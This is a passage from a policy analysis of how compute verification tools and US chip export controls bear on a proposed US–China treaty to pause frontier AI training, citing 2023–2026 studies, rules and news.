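| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the power | high | under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits | high | under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns, with one look at the code | high | under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | medium | under 1 year |
| Re-running declared work | medium | 1–5 years |
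| Chips that can run models but not train them | medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure processors | medium | 2–5 years |

They concluded that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before anyone could use them. Governments in a hurry could make up for this by giving inspectors more access. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read all the code that runs on a cluster don't need new technology.

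### Prototypes in 2026

Two years later the technology had reached the pilot stage. Amodo, a hardware firm, was building a system to re-run work from a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using devices that copy the traffic on the network cables. Lucid Computing, a startup, had fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Both descriptions come from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo has an interest in the work, but the paper calls for many more teams and does not present either system as ready for use.

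The field grew quickly from almost nothing. nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, described verification as an "orphaned problem" that influential people had noticed but nobody had organised to solve. In May 2026 a meeting on the subject drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support verification tools. Fortune (2026) explained that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the labs wanted a neutral check that would hold them all to the same rules. One proposal from the think tank IFP is a consortium of government and industry that would build a "fully verifiable data center".

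Commentators disagree about whether a treaty has to wait for these tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* implies in its title that it does not, and argues against sceptics who think countries would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until verification allowed their owners to switch them back on. The two positions are compatible, since it is easy to verify that a data centre is switched off. But a treaty that turned off the AI services people use every day would be much harder to win support for than MIRI's draft, which promises to keep them.

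In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a more modest scheme that might come first. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every softer limit on AI research depends on such reporting and auditing, including limits that aren't stated in terms of compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

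Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how companies would log their chip-hours. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. They don't think their basic method could withstand companies determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, but not to verify compliance with MIRI's ban. If the error is a share of all compute, it amounts to 4.3 million chip-hours a month in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, enough for 15 runs at the Strict Threshold.

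### Old chips and distributed training

Shavit's method needs chips with the right security features, but by 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without these features. A year later, Scher and Thiergart estimated that millions of AI chips existed. Governments may be unable to upgrade the old chips, or even find them, and the system cannot detect training runs small enough for an owner to do on them. Shavit expected this problem to shrink as newer chips outperformed the old ones, but better training methods make it worse by making the old chips more useful.

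Shavit's snapshots still work when training is spread over many sites, since every chip holds its own evidence. Bandwidth limits are more vulnerable to this kind of training, because they assume that chips must exchange a lot of data to train together. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that new techniques could undermine this assumption, and the draft treaty would restrict research on such techniques.

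The same techniques might make gaming hardware useful for large runs. An H100 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. Research that Shavit cites suggests that people could still train large models on such cards, but that it would be substantially slower and more expensive. Inspectors might then have to go back to looking for data centres, or keep track of the high-capacity switches that connect the machines.

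### When running a model is research

Most of these methods are meant to distinguish training from inference, on the view that training is the dangerous part. Scher and colleagues wrote that controls on training alone would no longer be enough once AI could automate much AI research, and they wanted the halt to begin before then. Their draft therefore depends on existing models being unable to advance the field much just by running.

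Reports from 2026 put this in doubt. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

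Bandwidth limits are meant to permit inference, which includes using AI to develop better training methods. The draft treaty's code checks could still catch a new method if someone used it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP, but not in a smaller one.

Inspectors would therefore have to know which model is running and what it is working on. Identifying the model is easier, because its parameters sit in the chips' memory while it runs and Shavit's snapshots could capture them. Amodo lists the model's identity among the claims that verification might prove. It is harder to establish what the model is being used for, since a request to speed up a piece of code could come from a games company or from a hidden AI laboratory. To tell which, an inspector might have to read the private requests of ordinary users, or trust another AI to read them. Scher and Thiergart also suggest building models that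 refuse to help anyone break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

These checks work only if the models stay inside monitored data centres, and Scher and Thiergart would protect them there against theft. Models that developers have already published can no longer be confined in this way, and Shavit, like Scher and colleagues, rejects policing personal computers.

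## How the proposals treat existing US chip controls

The United States already decides unilaterally which countries may buy most of the world's AI chips. Its controls date from October 2022 and mainly target China. MIRI's draft treaty would put the two countries jointly in charge of those chips. Any negotiation would therefore start with controls in place that the United States built to hold China back.

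### Four years of controls

An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to send listed goods abroad. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licences. It also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

Shavit notes that the first rules denied China high-performance chips partly out of concern that China might use them to develop weapons or abuse human rights. A year later, BIS closed loopholes and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From November 2023, BIS also required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

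In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms and restricted exports of some models' parameters. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).

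This opened a gap, which Feith (2026) described to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream*. The Biden administration had made the older limits on Chinese subsidiaries part of the Diffusion Rule. Once officials stopped enforcing that rule, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and more powerful chips. In May 2026 BIS stated in guidance that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

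Meanwhile the government relaxed its limits on direct sales. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed the H20 again in July and approved the stronger H200 in December. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026.

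The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses Chinese companies that had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

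"Significant" means more than 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which for an H100 is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. But at the speed the draft treaty assumes, that many chips would reach its Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Chinese companies can still rent enough capacity, without a licence, for a training run that MIRI would ban.

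### Shavit and MIRI on the controls

In 2023, Shavit discussed the controls as an example of governments blocking all uses of a chip because they can't tell harmful uses from harmless ones. Shavit suggested that if the US and China agreed on a set of permitted uses and could verify that Chinese companies kept to them, it might be possible to "prevent or reverse future restrictions".

MIRI's 2024 study treats the controls more as a basis for verification. Inspectors need to know which chips to watch, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the US rules already separate AI chips from others. They also expect controls to make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments whose participation is crucial.

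They concede that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong protection against the theft of model parameters kept the United States ahead, because Washington could then regulate frontier AI through domestic law. Events in 2026 make both conditions look doubtful. Feith described large-scale smuggling and accused Chinese labs of "distillation attacks", in which a lab questions a rival's model many times and trains its own on the answers. This copies some of the model's abilities without stealing its parameters.

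MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) generally supported the rule, both for national security and to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It discussed how such controls relate to a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development and proposed changes to the limits on how much compute countries could import. It also asked officials to account for better training methods and the growing need to protect model parameters. MIRI's summary is dated 14 May 2025, the day after the government announced that it would abandon the rule, but MIRI had said that its comments applied to US export policy in general.

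### What Article VI would change

In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues call the US controls an especially relevant precedent. They also cite CoCom, through which Western countries jointly restricted exports to the Communist bloc during the Cold War, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China would be a target under a new CoCom, but Article VI of the draft would make it one of the two governments in charge:

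| | US controls, December 2026 | Article VI of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the US government | the treaty's technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| AI chips for China | H200s and weaker chips, case by case | presumed approved, and tracked |
| Chipmaking equipment for China | restricted, with gaps | only if the whole Executive Council agrees |
| AI chips for countries outside the treaty | depends on the country and buyer | presumed denied |
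| Renting chips abroad | licence needed for large amounts provided to Chinese companies | allowed on monitored chips, even for non-parties |

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They worry that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Their ban on unapproved sales to non-parties also covers advanced chips that aren't designed for AI. They say the treaty could later stop non-parties from renting chips too.

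China's main gain would be the presumption that it may buy any AI chip on the market. The United States would have less reason to block those sales, because monitored chips could run existing models but not train one more capable than the treaty allows. But Article VI doesn't require any government to repeal its own controls. The US controls are also meant to keep chips from the Chinese military, which could use existing models, so the United States might join the treaty and still refuse export licences.

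Both countries would give up some independence under the equipment rule. The rule covers domestic sales as well as exports, so an American toolmaker would need China's consent to supply a factory in Arizona if the machine counted as AI chipmaking equipment, and a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent to supply Huawei.

The rule would be even harder on Taiwan. Read literally, the treaty would create a presumption against selling ASML's machines to TSMC, Taiwan's most important company, because Taiwan would probably not be a party. Even if a special arrangement treated Taiwan as a party, Beijing could veto sales of new machines to TSMC. Scher and colleagues discuss how to inspect Taiwan's factories, but their commentary on Article VI doesn't address this veto.

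### How controls might help a treaty

Scher and Thiergart's argument about concentration is sound, since a treaty is easier to negotiate if three governments have large stocks of AI chips than if thirty do. Scher and colleagues accordingly recommend, in an appendix on what governments can do now, keeping the advanced chip supply chain in a small group of countries. But the argument applied best to the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chips nearly everywhere. It applies less well to the present controls, which focus on China and the countries through which it might obtain chips, because China would have to join the treaty however few chips it had.

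Controls might also create the records and tools that inspectors need. The November rule requires data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers add technical measures to detect diversion. Safety groups saw this opportunity early. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to BIS*, submitted to a consultation on export controls, promoted on-chip mechanisms that could report a chip's location or limit its use.

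The US is designing its chip sales register and tracking devices to catch Chinese buyers. An international inspector could still use the register, but China would have good reason to distrust a tracking device that Congress had ordered American companies to install. The two countries would probably have to redesign the devices together.

The last argument is that controls give Washington something to trade. Shavit's proposal depends on this, because China would accept verification in return for fewer restrictions. China has shown little interest in the concession already on offer, access to H200s. None had arrived by April 2026, and in November Bessent reported a "paucity of orders". He thought the Chinese were trying to develop their own chips. Feith offered other explanations, including that Chinese buyers were holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips through smuggling and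 rental.

Rented access to advanced chips seems to be worth more to Chinese labs. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Machines for making advanced chips would probably be worth even more, but Article VI would keep those under an American veto.

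The US has bargained over its export controls before, though not for limits on AI. In 2025 it introduced a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they at least half owned, then suspended it when China threatened to retaliate. If the US gives up controls to settle trade disputes, it will have fewer to offer in exchange for an AI treaty.

### How controls might hinder one

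The best-known objection is that cutting China off makes it build its own supply chain, which American records would not cover. Bessent's remark about the H200 fits this view. Feith rejects the objection, arguing that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is much older than the chip rules. By his argument, selling China more chips and machines would only help it become independent sooner.

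Feith cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Even so, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026).

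These numbers matter less for a treaty than for a race. Even by the lower estimate, the chips Huawei makes in one year could reach the Strict Threshold in less than five hours if each were only as fast as an H100, so inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories from the start. The controls are at most part of the cause of this problem, since Feith is probably right that China would have built the factories anyway, and they have kept the problem smaller by denying China the best machines.

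The controls have led more directly to smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Feith cites 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of about 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing capacity. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

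Feith takes the smuggling as evidence that the controls are hurting China, which may be true. But smuggled chips can be missing from the sales records that inspectors would rely on. If 1% of the median estimate of smuggled chips stayed hidden after a treaty took effect, those 6,600 chips could reach the Strict Threshold in under two days. The Chinese government might know where many of the smuggled chips are, but it would still have to declare chips that its companies and universities had obtained illegally. The US government would have to promise not to use the declarations to punish the buyers.

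Controls may also make the treaty's inspections look like another attempt to contain China. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the November rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). An American inspector counting chips in a Chinese data centre would gather the same information that the US Commerce Department wants for its controls.

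Neither ministry said that the controls rule out an agreement on AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the commerce ministry condemned new American restrictions while urging Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. That month Beijing proposed its own controls, which would require licenses to export 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that developers have already published and does not cover access through websites. It suggests that China objects less to export controls in general than to being their target, and it would give Beijing something of its own to trade.

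The controls may hurt a treaty's prospects most in Washington, by making a lead over China seem more valuable than a deal. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told the Commerce Department that its policy should maintain an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in total AI compute. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, Anthropic called for a stronger Diffusion Rule so that transformative AI would be developed in the United States. Bessent called the American labs' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who believes this has little reason to accept a treaty that would give up that lead.

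MIRI answers that a lead doesn't help if the leader builds an AI it can't control, and that the US lead, which MIRI estimated in 2025 at six months, is too short for a safe pause. The first argument persuades only people who share MIRI's view of the danger. The second is weaker than it was, because tighter controls could lengthen the lead, as Moonshot's reported fears suggest.

### Talks and controls in the same week

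The US and China have so far kept talking about AI despite their dispute over chips. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though the meeting produced no major breakthroughs. BIS announced the rule on rented chips on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia, and he met President Xi in Shenzhen three days later.

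When he met Trump, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The new controls did not stop the two leaders from making this promise, but it involves no inspections and requires neither side to give up any chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs were among the things that could test the détente.

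Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no common limits on risk. Their absence is a poor sign for a treaty that needs every state to join. It is weaker evidence about a deal between the two countries, which they have pursued through their own summits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami, where they still have a tariff truce to settle.
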